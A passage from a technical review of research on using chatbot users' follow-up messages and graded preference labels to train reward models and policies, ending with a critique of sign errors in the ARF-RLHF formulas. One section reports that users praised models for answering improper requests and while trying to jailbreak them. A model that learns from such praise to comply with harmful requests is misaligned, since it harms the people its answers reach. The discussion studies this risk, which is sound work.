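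These errors matter more for some uses than others. A developer who wants a list of common complaints can tolerate missing two-thirds of them. A developer who trains on each label separately would reward some answers that users disliked and punish some they were happy with. (Liu and colleagues went on to train models on their detected feedback, with mixed results.)

### Praise for harmful answers

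Even correctly detected praise may not reliably indicate a good answer. Liu and colleagues used Perspective API, an automatic rating tool, to score 6,000 user prompts for toxicity. From each collection, they took 1,000 prompts that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to negative feedback and 1,000 at random. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise scored as slightly more toxic than the others. When they read through examples, they found that users tended to praise a model for answering improper requests instead of refusing them. Some LMSYS users praised the model to coax it further while trying to "jailbreak" it, or get around its safety training.

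A model rewarded for such praise would learn to comply with harmful requests. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers chose the prompts with their automatic detector. If the detector mislabelled messages as often here as it did in the tests, most of the "praised" prompts had received no praise, and the real difference in toxicity could be larger than the measured one.

Refusals were too rare to explain the complaints. They made up about 2.5% of LMSYS responses and under 1% of WildChat responses, and the rate was about the same whether users went on to praise the model, complain or do neither.

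Liu and colleagues scored prompts on seven qualities, such as specificity and creativity. In LMSYS, prompts that drew praise averaged 0.18, against 0.31 for random ones. In WildChat, they averaged 0.33, slightly above the 0.31 for random prompts. The researchers suggest that WildChat users may have been praising good answers to challenging requests, but this is doubtful because the praised prompts scored lower than random ones on specificity, domain knowledge, problem solving and technical accuracy. They scored far higher on creativity (0.55 against 0.24), so the praise may have come largely from people who wanted stories and other creative writing.

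### SPUR: scoring a whole conversation

*Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) describes a more elaborate way to turn users' words into a satisfaction score, called Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics (SPUR). For each conversation in which the user clicked a thumbs up or down, GPT-4 gives up to three reasons, based on the user's messages, why the user was satisfied or dissatisfied. It then condenses all the reasons into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction.

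To score a new conversation, GPT-4 decides whether each of the 20 signs is present and, if so, rates its likely effect on the user's satisfaction from 1 to 10. The final score is

score = sum of satisfaction ratings − sum of dissatisfaction ratings

If a user writes "Thanks, but six minutes gave me a raw egg," GPT-4 might rate gratitude at 3 and inaccurate information at 8, for a score of −5 on a scale from −100 to 100.

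Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on 50,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They used about 400 to learn the signs of user satisfaction and 80% to check whether the score predicted the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. SPUR reached 75.4 on the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. GPT-4 without the learned signs scored 68.3. A simple linear regression on numerical representations of the text scored nearly as high as SPUR, at 73.3, so SPUR's main advantage on this data is that developers can see the reasons for a score.

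An off-the-shelf RLHF reward model scored only 52.7. Lin and colleagues conclude that reward models are poor measures of user satisfaction because they learn from people outside the conversation. The result gives some support to this conclusion, but they tested only one small public model.

SPUR's score has many grades, but Lin and colleagues checked it only against a binary label. Their results show that high scores tend to go with a thumbs up, but not that a user with a score of 60 is more satisfied than one with a score of 30. A training method that uses the size of the score would need this to be true.

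The signs also vary between products. Lin and colleagues applied the Bing Copilot signs to three collections of task-based dialogues, such as hotel bookings and film recommendations. Learning new signs for each collection improved F1 by 13% on average. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) re-tested SPUR on the same three collections with an added neutral category for scores near zero, and most of SPUR's results were below 50%. Three categories are harder to predict than two, and SPUR was not designed for a neutral category, but many real follow-ups are neutral.

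### Longer and happier replies

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used cruder signals instead of interpreting what users meant. Their data included 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a social chatbot that Meta had released to the public. For each message, they recorded whether the user replied, how long the reply was, and whether existing classifiers rated the reply as positive or joyful. They trained a model to predict these reactions from the conversation so far. BlenderBot generated 20 candidate messages, and the model picked the one most likely to get the desired reaction.

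Five crowdworkers voted between each chosen reply and BlenderBot's usual one. A language model also checked the replies for bad behaviour, and its results matched the researchers' judgements more than 90% of the time. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| Reaction sought | Lead over usual replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
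|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual replies) | – | 17% | 9% |
| Any reply | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Seeking long replies from users produced the largest improvement in human votes, but it also made the chatbot unfriendly more often. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have antagonised users into responding. Seeking joy halved the share of controversial messages. It also raised the share of the chatbot's replies that asked for information from 32.5% to 49%, and the researchers note that users do not always want more questions.

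Because the crowdworkers judged only the new replies, the experiment shows that reply length and joy can help to select better messages in social chat, but it does not show that they measure how satisfied the original users were. Reply length may also be a less useful signal in other settings, since a long reply to a coding assistant may well be a pasted error message.

### Checking against users' own labels

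Most studies check software's ratings of user satisfaction against an outside reader's, but the reader may misjudge the user in the same way. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), for instance, had a language model rate satisfaction on a five-point scale, and human reviewers agreed with it in over 87% of cases. The reviewers treated words such as "don't" and "not" as signs of dissatisfaction and thanks as a sign of satisfaction, but a programmer who writes "now don't print the blank lines" may be happy with the code so far.

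Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used a stricter test. They took 107 English ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them, and tried to identify those answers from the user's next message. Of the 824 messages, 17.8% followed a marked answer. Their measure averages a detector's precision as it flags more messages, so random guessing would score about 17.8%.

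GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, scored 25.9% when given only the user's message and 19.9% when also given the chatbot's preceding answer. The extra context apparently caused it to misclassify changes of topic as dissatisfaction. A much smaller model trained on the labels scored 33.1% from the user's message and 32.0% from the chatbot's answer alone, so the user's reaction was only slightly more informative than the answer. The sample is small, and messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and test data, which may have inflated the trained models' scores.

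The examples help explain the low scores. One user asked for an Instagram bio, received it and wrote only "SHORTER". Another asked for "10 more" uses for a brick and then "5 more". Both users had marked the preceding answer as dissatisfying, but a stranger could easily read "5 more" as a sign of interest. The dataset also contains nearly identical messages that some users wrote when dissatisfied and others when not. Better software cannot fully solve this problem because the words alone don't show whether a user was dissatisfied.

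### Language, culture and expertise

Saito and colleagues repeated part of the test in Polish, Spanish and Japanese. In English, comparing a message with the same user's previous one had raised one detection method's score from 20.0% to 32.8%, partly because some dissatisfied users changed their writing style. The comparison produced no such gain in Polish or Japanese.

A Japanese user looking for a television programme told ChatGPT "No, that's the one currently airing on terrestrial television" (in translation), but had not marked the previous answer as dissatisfying. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' categories would class this reply as a correction, which is a form of negative feedback. Saito and colleagues mention earlier findings that Japanese speakers disclose less about themselves than English speakers, which might make their dissatisfaction harder to see. The evidence for cultural differences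 is weak because the study had 26 Japanese conversations, 20 Polish and 6 Spanish, and the researchers could not separate the effects of culture from those of sample size and method.

Programmers often report a problem without any emotional language. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) has a third label, "Cannot Judge", for cases such as a new error message pasted without comment. Its guidelines also treat an apology from the chatbot as a sign that the user has just complained, which could be misleading if a model routinely apologises without a complaint.

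Expertise could affect these measures in a similar way. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) uses SPUR scores to study how a mismatch in expertise between user and chatbot affects the user's experience. If experts correct errors bluntly while beginners thank the chatbot for answers they cannot check, experts will get lower scores even when both groups are equally satisfied. Habitually polite users could likewise get higher scores than equally satisfied users who are less polite. Lin and colleagues reported SPUR's accuracy for Bing Copilot users as a whole, so their results don't show whether either effect occurs.

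### Who speaks and who leaves

About two-thirds of the LMSYS conversations ended after one answer, so they contain no follow-up. Some of those users had what they needed, and others gave up. Pang and colleagues' results suggest that treating silence as disapproval is a mistake. When they chose messages that were likely to get any reply, the chatbot became more controversial and was no better liked.

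The 15-to-1 ratio of negative to positive feedback depends on how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users were to comment, as well as on how many were dissatisfied. It could arise if 94% of users were dissatisfied and everyone was equally likely to comment, or if only half were dissatisfied but they were 15 times as likely to comment. In datasets where researchers, rather than the users themselves, label satisfaction, positive examples can outnumber negative ones. According to *CAUSE*, a study of task-based dialogue, the standard benchmarks for estimating satisfaction consist mostly of dialogues with satisfied users, so the detection of dissatisfaction is poorly tested.

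Feedback buttons capture a different group of users than follow-up messages do. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs up or down. Lin and colleagues tracked both kinds of feedback in Bing Copilot for a week and found more positive feedback in clicks and more negative feedback in text. Developers who replaced the buttons with follow-up messages would therefore collect more complaints but lose much of the approval.

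Conversation logs are most useful for identifying errors, because users who correct the chatbot often say what was wrong. They are much weaker evidence that an answer was good. A user who asks how long to boil an egg usually thanks the chatbot before cooking it, and many never return to report how it turned out.

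## Graded against binary labels on the same data

Testing whether finer labels train better models requires a controlled comparison that changes only the labels, because in recorded conversations the users, questions and answers vary too.

Developers often have the data to compare graded and binary labels. For the Llama 3 models, Meta's annotators marked how strongly they preferred one answer over another on a four-level scale. The developers then merged the top two levels and discarded every pair in the bottom two. Liu and colleagues, who proved the guarantee for ordinal labels, call this a waste of information and tried to measure how much the lost detail helps.

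### Simulated labels with more or fewer levels

A 27-billion-parameter reward model, standing in for people, estimated the probability that one answer was better in each of about 80,000 answer pairs from a public dataset. The researchers recorded each estimate at four levels of detail and trained small reward models on each version, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table shows how each format records an estimate of 80% and how often the trained models ranked two answers correctly. "New pairs" come from the same dataset. RewardBench is a separate test with 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer.

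| Label | Record of an 80% estimate | Llama, new pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, new pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 (80% of the time) or 0 | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 1 (60% of the time) or 0.5 | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 0.8 | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 0.8 | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

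On new pairs, the gains are about the same size as the variation between repeated runs. On RewardBench, most of the benefit came from adding a middle level for two answers that are about equally good, which raised accuracy by about 3.5 points. Each further refinement added roughly a point or less.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit of finer labels. The labels came from a 27-billion-parameter model that ranked first on RewardBench's leaderboard at the time, and a more detailed label preserves more of the information in that model's estimate. Human annotators don't have estimates that precise.

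In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of pairs at 32,768 but replaced some of the decided pairs with ties. Every mixture improved accuracy on new pairs. On RewardBench, Gemma improved from 83.2% to 84.9% when a quarter of the pairs were ties, while Llama hardly changed. With half tied, both models did slightly worse than with no ties. Training only on ties failed completely, because a model can minimize the loss by giving every answer the same reward.

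### Human grades in the reward model

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) was the first comparison of ratings and preferences that used the same annotators and the same answers. Three to five annotators judged each pair of answers. Each rated both answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which answer was better and whether it was "slightly better", "better" or "much better". They also wrote down their reasons. After filtering, 7,118 pairs remained.

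The researchers turned the three strengths into a number m of 1, 2 or 3, and put it into the reward-model loss in two ways:

margin loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B) − m)

weighted loss = −m log σ(r(A) − r(B))

The margin loss pushes the rewards of the two responses further apart when the preference is stronger. The weighted loss has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with each loss and tested the models on RewardBench.

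| Training signal | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Order only (binary) | 91.5 |
| Order, with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Order, with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then order with strength as a weight | 93.7 |

Weighting each pair by preference strength helped, but using strength to set the margin made no difference. Wang and colleagues concluded that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little, as long as the loss makes full use of what annotators recorded. Ratings and comparisons also contained partly different information. In 45.5% of pairs whose answers received the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one, so a comparison can pick up a difference too small for a five-point scale.

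The result is limited evidence about ordinary feedback because NVIDIA filtered the data. It removed the 10% of pairs on which annotators disagreed most and the 22% whose average preference rounded to zero. Agreement on direction and strength rose from a moderate kappa of 0.49 before any filtering to 0.88 in the final data. The comparison therefore left out the close calls that Liu and colleagues' middle level was designed for.

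The annotators' written reasons did not help. A model trained to write a justification before choosing the better answer scored 88.1, while one trained only to choose scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues caution that more data or more structured comments might change this result.

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* examined the same question in HelpSteer3, a later NVIDIA dataset, without training a reward model. The researchers measured how well each part of an annotation predicted which answer the majority preferred. One annotator's binary choice supplied most of the information, as expected because the majority's choice is also binary, and strength scores and comments added only a little. Comments added about 0.9 bits of information beyond the binary choice when the researchers instead predicted how strongly the annotator preferred an answer. One bit is enough to answer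 a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Afsharrad and colleagues ran the most recent direct test on human grades. Their method learns from the data how large a reward gap each grade represents. They trained reward models from three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They compared their method with the margin loss, the weighted loss and a "soft label" loss, which treats each grade as a fixed probability that one answer is better than the other.

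The main version of the learned method came first in seven of the 12 comparisons across two benchmarks. The soft-label loss has the same form as Liu and colleagues' loss, but on human grades it was the weakest of the three fixed formulas in four of the six RewardBench comparisons. Human grades probably don't correspond to fixed probabilities.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained a Llama model on HelpSteer2 with binary labels and with graded ones, then counted each version's errors on RewardBench. The binary version made 433 errors and the graded version made 282. When the graded version ranked two responses wrongly, their rewards differed by 0.5 on average, compared with 3.8 for the binary version. This difference in gaps is harder to interpret than the error counts, because the graded method penalises large thresholds, which may shrink all its rewards.

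Miscalibrated grades did little harm to the learned method. When the researchers moved every label by one level, the average RewardBench score stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 for clean labels. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones also did no visible harm. A consistently harsh or generous annotator would therefore be less of a problem than the fixed formulas suggest. However, these results concern only reward model accuracy, as Afsharrad and colleagues did not train a policy.

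### A larger margin for a stronger preference

In DPO, any information about strength has to enter the policy's own loss. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, added a margin that grows with the difference between the scores people gave the two answers:

loss = −log σ(lead − offset)

offset = α log(score of A − score of B)

The lead is A's DPO reward minus B's, so it measures how far training has moved the policy towards A. The constant α controls the strength of the effect, and setting it to zero gives ordinary DPO.

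Suppose an annotator gives the short egg answer, A, 6 out of 7 and the long answer, B, 3 out of 7. With α at 1, the offset is log 3, or about 1.1. The "push" in the table is the factor that scales the training step for this pair.

| A's lead | DPO loss | DPO push | Loss with offset | Push with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 1.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
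| 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

When A's lead reaches 1.1, DPO's push is half what it was at the start, while the version with the offset still pushes as hard as DPO did at the start. With β at 0.5, the value in the paper's summarisation test, a lead of 1.1 means that A's probability relative to B's is nine times what it was before training. If the annotator had scored the answers 6 and 5, the offset would be log 1, which is zero, and the pair would count the same as in DPO.

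For the summarisation test, Amini and colleagues used Reddit post summaries that people had scored on a seven-point scale. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model on the same pairs with and without the offset, then had GPT-4 compare the two models' summaries of 100 new posts. They repeated the comparison at five temperature settings, which control how random the word choices are. The offset version won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. With only 100 posts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the average of 54% is weak evidence of an improvement.

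The offset helped more when a classifier supplied the scores. In a test on reducing toxic language, the offset version almost halved toxicity with 8,000 or 9,000 training pairs, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came closer to the offset version, which suggests that information about the strength of each preference can partly replace additional pairs. But the classifier's score also defined the goal in this test, so the grades had none of the noise of human ratings.

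NVIDIA's team also trained policies with DPO versions of its three losses. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a language model judge prefers a policy's answer to a reference answer, the binary version scored 40.4%, the margin version 41.1% and the weighted version 41.0%, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts, all three scored about 53. Using preference strength had improved the reward model by 1.2 points but made no measurable difference to the policies trained with DPO.

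Changing the training algorithm mattered much more. With the team's best reward model, the policy trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of PPO, scored 57.6% on AlpacaEval and 85.0 on Arena-Hard. The policy trained with PPO scored 43.8% and 58.6. Both policies learned from newly generated answers that the reward model scored, so their lead over DPO doesn't isolate the effect of graded labels.

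*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) reports a clearer gain in the policy. Its method starts with a margin based on how strongly annotators said they preferred one answer to the other. It divides each answer's log-probability ratio by the answer's length in tokens, so that long answers don't dominate. It also learns a scale between 0.5 and 2 for each prompt, and divides the difference between the lead and the margin by that scale. A higher scale makes the loss less sensitive to how far a pair misses its margin, which suits prompts where preferences are uncertain.

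Khorasani and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the human labels in HelpSteer3 with this method and, separately, with ordinary DPO. A reward model rated the new method's answers higher in 68.0% of comparisons on a set of 400 prompts and 65.3% on another set of 800. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the new method scored 21.6% and DPO scored 16.4%.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the graded labels. SimPO, an earlier method that adjusts for length but does not use preference strength, scored 15.3%, so adjusting for length is probably not the whole explanation. But SimPO also leaves the starting policy out of its loss, which could have lowered its score. The prompt scale may also contribute to the gain. According to the paper, this scale may reflect errors in the auxiliary models used to estimate it as well as real uncertainty.

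### Several kinds of feedback together

Developers can use more than one type of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types across ten simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run or merging a car into traffic. Four were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two, which the researchers call descriptive, were scores for groups of similar situations and comparisons between such groups. Scripts with access to the true reward generated the feedback in place of humans, producing 10,000 items of each type. The team trained a separate reward model on each type, then used each model to train an agent with PPO.

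No type of feedback was best on every task. Other types matched or beat comparisons across the tasks, and descriptive feedback usually produced the best agents, although it would be hard to collect from people. When the researchers added noise, reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons both deteriorated more than those trained on descriptions. Ratings were not generally more robust than comparisons.

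Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of all six reward models to combine the feedback types. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the combination matched the best single type. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the average single type, apparently because poor signals can dilute good ones, and weighting the predictions by confidence did not fix this.

The experiment also gives a reason for caution about the reward-model results. In Ant, a four-legged robot task, the learned rewards correlated closely with the true reward, but the agents performed poorly. In the Humanoid task, agents came close to expert performance although the correlation was much weaker. Across all the tasks, the correlation poorly predicted the trained agents' performance. If language models behave similarly, the gains that Liu and colleagues and Afsharrad and colleagues measured on RewardBench may not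 produce better chatbots. NVIDIA's DPO results are consistent with this.

### When comparisons beat the scores behind them

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) found that discarding part of a graded signal can improve training. They used data from an earlier study, GUIDE, in which 50 people each watched agents learn three computer games and continuously rated the agents' behavior from −1 to 1 for five or ten minutes per game. GUIDE then trained a model to predict these scores so that the agents could keep learning after the people had left. Ji and Chen reused the scores and the partly trained agents, and changed only how the reward model learned from the scores.

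The method takes ten consecutive clips, covering about five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs. In each pair, the clip with the higher score wins, unless the scores differ by less than 5% of the scale's range, in which case the pair counts as a tie. It then fits a Bradley-Terry model to these pairs without using the original scores again.

Comparing scores given within a few seconds of each other can help because people's standards change as an agent improves. Suppose an agent should explore a maze instead of standing still. Early on, a rater gives exploring 0.6 and standing still 0.3. Several minutes later, the rater expects more and gives exploring −0.2 and standing still −0.5. Exploring scores higher both times, but an untrained agent mostly stands still and a better one mostly explores. If 90% of the clips of standing still come from the early period and 90% of the clips of exploring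 come from the later one, standing still averages 0.22 and exploring −0.12. A model trained to predict the raw scores would learn to score standing still higher, whereas comparisons within five seconds would favour exploring every time.

Ji and Chen found signs of this drift in the data. The same person often gave very different scores to nearly identical clips from different parts of a session.

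Raters' reaction time could cause a similar problem, although Ji and Chen do not examine it. If an agent is steadily improving and the rater reacts a second late, every clip's score is slightly too low, but comparisons between clips are still correct. If the agent suddenly makes a mistake, however, a late reaction can put neighbouring clips in the wrong order, even within a short window.

Ji and Chen judged the methods by how well the trained agents played. With the 15 raters who had done best on cognitive tests, comparisons produced better agents than GUIDE's predicted scores in all three games. With all 50 raters, comparisons produced slightly worse agents in one game, Find Treasure. Local comparisons correct for a rater whose standards drift, but they don't help when the rater is inattentive or inconsistent from one second to the next.

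Two further tests support the explanation. Performance fell when the researchers drew pairs from the whole session instead of from five-second windows, as expected if drift is the problem. It also fell when they removed ties and forced every pair to have a winner, so a three-level label worked better than a strictly binary one, as Liu and colleagues also found on RewardBench.

The best version of Pref-GUIDE uses even more finely graded labels. It trains a reward model for each of the 50 people, has all 50 models vote on each pair, and uses the share of votes as the label. If 40 models vote for one clip and 10 for the other, the label is 0.8. These labels produced better agents than a simple majority vote, which would label the same pair 1. They worked well even with all 50 raters included, and in two of the games the agents outperformed those trained on rewards that experts designed by hand.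 The results are evidence for graded labels that measure agreement between people, and against using one person's unadjusted scores over a long session.

Chatbot developers can't copy the five-second window directly, because successive answers usually respond to different requests. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, 2025) adapts the idea to ordinary preference pairs by estimating the strength of each preference from indirect signals, such as how quickly someone chose or how many annotators agreed. These signals are unreliable in absolute terms, since a slow choice may only mean the answers were long. ResponseRank therefore ranks preferences from weaker to stronger using only relative differences in the signal, and only where such comparisons are locally valid. In language-model tests with annotator agreement as the signal, it learned more from a given number of labels.

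## The ARF experiment: satisfaction trajectories against PPO and DPO

Zhang (2025), in *ARF-RLHF*, proposes a method that takes its grades from what users write unprompted, which none of those experiments did. Zhang claims that the method, Adaptive Reward-Following (ARF), trains better models than PPO and DPO do with binary labels. ARF infers a satisfaction score from each user follow-up, adds up the scores over a conversation to form a preference trajectory, and trains the policy on the totals with a new algorithm called TraceBias. On models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, Zhang reports average gains of 3.3% over PPO and 7.6% over DPO.

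### From a follow-up to three probabilities

The static satisfaction scorer is a small language model that reads only the user's follow-up message. It gives each token three scores, one each for negative, neutral and positive sentiment. It then averages each score over the message and converts the averages into probabilities that add up to 1. For "Right time, but far too long", it might give 0.5 for negative, 0.3 for neutral and 0.2 for positive.

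Zhang trained the scorer on 78,630 samples from four public datasets, which include everyday conversations, people's accounts of emotional experiences, and tweets. The datasets use different emotion tags, so Zhang placed the tags on a seven-step scale, then merged the steps into three classes. Anger, fear and confusion count as negative, curiosity as neutral, and surprise as positive.

The scorer classified 70% to 76% of test messages correctly, depending on the dataset. This measures how well it recognises emotion, which is only loosely related to satisfaction with an answer. A user who writes "I'm scared this lump is serious" is afraid of the lump and may be grateful for the chatbot's advice. The user in Saito and colleagues' data who wrote only "SHORTER" was dissatisfied but named no emotion. Zhang draws on psycholinguistic research to argue that people share stable conventions for expressing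 satisfaction, but the recorded conversations give this little support.

### Scoring answers that have no follow-up

During training, the policy writes new answers that no user has seen, so the static scorer has nothing to read. Zhang therefore trains another model, the ARF scorer, to read a prompt and an answer and predict the probabilities the static scorer would assign to the user's reaction. In other words, it is a reward model with labels inferred from follow-ups. Its loss is

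loss = −(n log n′ + u log u′ + p log p′)

Here n, u and p are the static scorer's probabilities for negative, neutral and positive, and n′, u′ and p′ are the ARF scorer's predictions. The loss is lowest when the two sets match. A mildly positive follow-up (p = 0.5) and a delighted one (p = 0.9) therefore give the ARF scorer different targets, whereas a plain "positive" label would give it the same target for both.

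The ARF scorer starts as a copy of the static scorer, which was trained to judge the tone of messages. Until the ARF scorer has been trained on enough feedback, it probably rates an answer partly by how cheerful it sounds.

Zhang keeps updating the ARF scorer as feedback arrives, so the signal is continuous in both senses. Training only on recent feedback can make a model lose what it learned earlier, so Zhang uses experience replay, in which some training steps use an example from the original emotion data instead of new feedback. The table shows the scorer's accuracy on a new preference, built from the GSM8K set of school maths problems, and on the emotion data.

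| Training | New preference | Emotion data |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting scorer) | 53.5% | 73.8% |
| New feedback only | 60.6% | 59.3% |
| Half new feedback, half replay | 56.4% | 70.9% |

Replay preserved most of the scorer's accuracy on emotions but removed more than half of the improvement on the new preference. It is unclear whether this tradeoff is good, because the ARF scorer is meant to rate answers, not classify emotional messages.

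### Stretching and updating the feedback

A single user supplies little feedback, so Zhang multiplies it by replacing words with synonyms and cutting conversations short at random points. The altered copies have no follow-ups of their own. Each one gets a blend of the two scorers' outputs, and Zhang uses the same formula to update stored scores as a user's tastes change:

weight = σ(k × (similarity − 0.5))

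blended score = weight × new score + (1 − weight) × old score

A "score" here is a set of three probabilities. The cosine similarity between two sets is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. Zhang recommends setting k between 4 and 8.

Suppose a user once liked long answers, and the database holds one scored 0.7 positive, 0.2 neutral and 0.1 negative. The user now wants short answers, and the updated ARF scorer gives the same answer 0.1 positive, 0.2 neutral and 0.7 negative. The two scores have a similarity of 0.33, so with k at 6 the new score gets a weight of 0.27. The blended score is 0.54 positive and 0.26 negative, which still marks the answer as good. If the scorer gives the same output again, the next rescoring brings the blend to 0.26 positive and 0.54 negative. The formula gives new evidence the least weight when it differs most from the old, which protects against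 a single odd update but delays the response to a real change in preference.

To test whether the scorer could follow changing preferences, Zhang introduced a new preference every 500 training steps and later reversed the earliest ones. Average scores should have fallen after the reversals. With rescoring, they fell by 9.4% for Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and by 0.5% for GSM8K. Without it, they rose by 7.8% and 3.7%.

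In this test, a "preference" meant favouring one dataset over another. Maths problems and general instructions differ in subject, vocabulary and format, so a small model can easily tell them apart. The test does not cover the harder problem of learning that a user prefers the shorter of two answers on the same subject.

### From scores to a training step

TraceBias reduces the three probabilities to one number between −1 and 1:

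S = P(positive) − P(negative)

The score leaves out the neutral probability. In Zhang's example, a follow-up rated 0.02 positive, 0.90 neutral and 0.08 negative scores −0.06 and hardly affects training. Zhang argues that a scorer with only 70% accuracy is therefore good enough. This does reduce the effect of errors the scorer makes when it is unsure, but not of confident ones.

For each prompt, the algorithm compares the policy's new answer with a reference, which is an earlier answer stored in the database. It keeps a running total of the scores for each:

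total after turn i = S₁ + γS₂ + … + γ^(i−1)Sᵢ

The discount factor γ makes later turns count slightly less. Zhang set it to 0.99.

Like PPO, TraceBias also tracks how much the answer's probability has changed, but it averages the change over the answer's tokens:

ratio = exp(average log-probability now − average log-probability under the reference policy)

If training makes every token in a 100-token answer 1% more probable, the whole answer becomes 2.7 times as probable, but the ratio of new to old probability, averaged over tokens, rises only to 1.01. Zhang combines this averaging with the averaging inside the scorer and calls the pair the Double Average Method. The method replaces PPO's clipping and is meant to stop long answers from dominating the updates.

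The loss adds up the turns of a conversation:

loss = −Σ (reference total − new total) × ratio

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg and then how to peel it.

| Question | New answer: positive, negative | New answer's S | Reference: positive, negative | Reference's S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Peeling | 0.2, 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2 |

The policy's new answer scores higher than the reference on boiling and lower on peeling. Its running total is 0.6 after the boiling question and 0.6 − 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.303 after the peeling question. The reference totals are 0 and 0.198. Subtracting the new totals from the reference totals gives −0.6 for boiling and −0.105 for peeling. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.705.

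### Errors in the printed formulas

Training lowers the loss, and in this example the loss falls when the good answer becomes less probable. The loss rises to 0.765 if the ratio for the boiling answer rises to 1.1, and drops to 0.645 if the ratio falls to 0.9. The formula as printed would therefore train the policy away from answers that beat the reference.

The cause is a reversed subtraction. In PPO, a better-than-expected answer has a positive advantage. Zhang subtracts the new score from the reference score, which makes the advantage negative for a good answer, and also puts a minus sign in front of the loss.

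The pseudo-code uses the same signs and then adjusts the policy to reduce the loss. In Zhang's first version, from July 2025, two formulas in the appendix lacked the outer minus sign and would have trained the policy in the right direction. The October revision adds the minus sign to the appendix formula for the loss, which now has the same error as the main text. The software used in the experiments probably had the right sign, because a policy trained to avoid high-scoring answers is unlikely to have beaten the other methods on that score. There appears to be no public code to confirm this.

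Correcting the sign exposes a problem with the running total. The peeling answer was worse than its reference, but its corrected advantage is +0.105 because the total includes credit for the good answer about boiling that came before it. Training would therefore make the peeling answer more probable. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with the rewards that follow it, because an action cannot affect earlier rewards.

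| Answer | Advantage as printed | With the sign corrected | Counting only this turn and later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling (better than reference) | −0.600 | +0.600 | +0.105 |
| Peeling (worse than reference) | −0.105 | +0.105 | −0.500 |

The last column accounts for the boiling answer's share of responsibility for what came afterwards, and it correctly penalises the peeling answer. Zhang's first version states this standard rule in its background section, but its formula for TraceBias adds up the scores from all the turns, which would give both answers +0.105. The October version changed to the running total, which matches the pseudo-code. The problem grows as the conversation gets longer, because by the tenth turn an answer's own score is one of ten terms in its total.

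The pseudo-code also replays the user's messages from a stored conversation while the policy writes new answers between them. If the stored answer left out the boiling time, the user might have written "ok but how many minutes??", and the policy would have to respond to this complaint even if its own answer had given the time. A score for the later turns would partly reflect how well the policy handled a conversation that no longer made sense.

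Zhang supports the algorithm with a derivation that presents PPO, DPO and TraceBias as versions of one approach, in which an advantage determines how far each answer's probability moves. The derivation shows that the three methods have similar aims, but to do so it leaves out PPO's clipping and DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting policy, both of which keep training stable. TraceBias has neither, and Schulman and colleagues' simulated robots did far worse without clipping.

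Zhang uses averaging instead of clipping. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on maths problems, TraceBias had smaller and steadier gradients than PPO. Gradients set the size of each training step. But dividing by an answer's length automatically shrinks them, so smaller gradients alone don't show that a model is learning better.

### How the experiment was set up

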